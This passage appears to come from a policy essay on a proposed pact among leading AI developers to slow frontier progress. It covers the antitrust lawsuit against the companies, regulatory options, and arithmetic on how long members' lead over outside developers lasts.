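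On 18 September, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI business) in a federal court in California. They allege an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products, and want triple damages and a court order ending the agreement. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as acceptance. They present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and the decision not to wait as proof of intent.

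The complaint does not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Its weak point is proving an agreement, because several executives can favour slowing down without promising one another anything. Lehane's statement is more useful to the subscribers, but companies can discuss how to test models without agreeing to delay them. The subscribers may also struggle to show harm, since the companies kept releasing stronger models that autumn. OpenAI's September pause could help them show harm, but it is not evidence of a deal if OpenAI decided on it alone. Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because company lawyers now know that a chief executive's friendly reply to a rival may be quoted in a complaint.

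Some critics think the companies want an exemption for other reasons. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to discuss release dates could easily go on to discuss prices or how to keep out newcomers. Felstead favours cooperation on safety but also opposes a general exemption for AI companies, and wants only a narrow mechanism with conditions that rule out ordinary collusion. In an earlier Lawfare article, Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The agencies have already opened an inquiry into guidance on cooperation between competitors.

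Guidance is quick to issue and easy to withdraw if companies abuse it. But it does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit. Guidance would probably encourage joint testing and shared incident reports more than a joint delay. A law that required all developers to stop at a set threshold would remove most of the problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but, as of June, the least likely in the near term. So developers may need government help even for a pledge meant to work without regulation.

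A worldwide pact would also have to satisfy other countries' laws. Constantin reports that the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only comparable protection for standards set by competitors applies to sustainability standards.

### Developers outside the pact

A pact can survive with some developers outside it if its members are far enough ahead. Suppose the members lead by six months of normal progress, and outsiders advance at the members' normal speed. If the members slow to half speed, the outsiders catch up after 12 months. If the members stop completely, the outsiders catch up after six. In both cases, the members have delayed their own progress by six months when the outsiders catch up. Whatever speed they choose, members cannot delay by more than the length of their lead without falling behind.

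In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were Chinese and some months behind the leading American systems. That lead would not cover the extra year or two that Amodei wants unless the outsiders also slowed down. In the example, if outsiders advanced at 80% of the members' normal speed, members at half speed would stay ahead for 20 months and gain 10 months of delay. This is why Amodei combines pacing with restrictions on exports to China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and that it has other ways to restrain China.

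A slowdown by the leading companies may also slow the outsiders, who learn from the leaders' published research and train on their models' answers. But impatient researchers and investors might move to companies outside the pact. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, so the pact's members should regularly measure how far ahead of outsiders they are.

Chinese developers could join a pact only if both governments tolerated it. Amodei welcomes the White House's agreement with China on a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline could build trust, but it doesn't limit what either country develops. Amodei rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

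Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Altman's idea for an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies, and use access to frontier models and markets to make outsiders comply. This would work better on companies that want to sell in America than on a foreign developer with a large home market. Governments would have to run the forum, because private companies that jointly refuse to deal with a competitor may also break antitrust law.

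Meta is an easier case, since an American law could bind it whether or not Zuckerberg agreed. Open-weight models are a harder case because their developers cannot recall them and no pact can bind everyone who downloads one. But training a model beyond the frontier still takes enormous computing power, so a limit on the largest training runs would need to cover only a few organisations.

Members could protect themselves with an exit rule, such as returning to full speed if an outsider came within two months of them. If they started with a six-month lead and worked at half speed while outsiders worked at full speed, they would reach that point after eight months, having gained four months for safety work. Evaluators could measure the gap to an open-weight model by testing it. If a developer kept its model secret, they would have to rely on intelligence agencies or guess.
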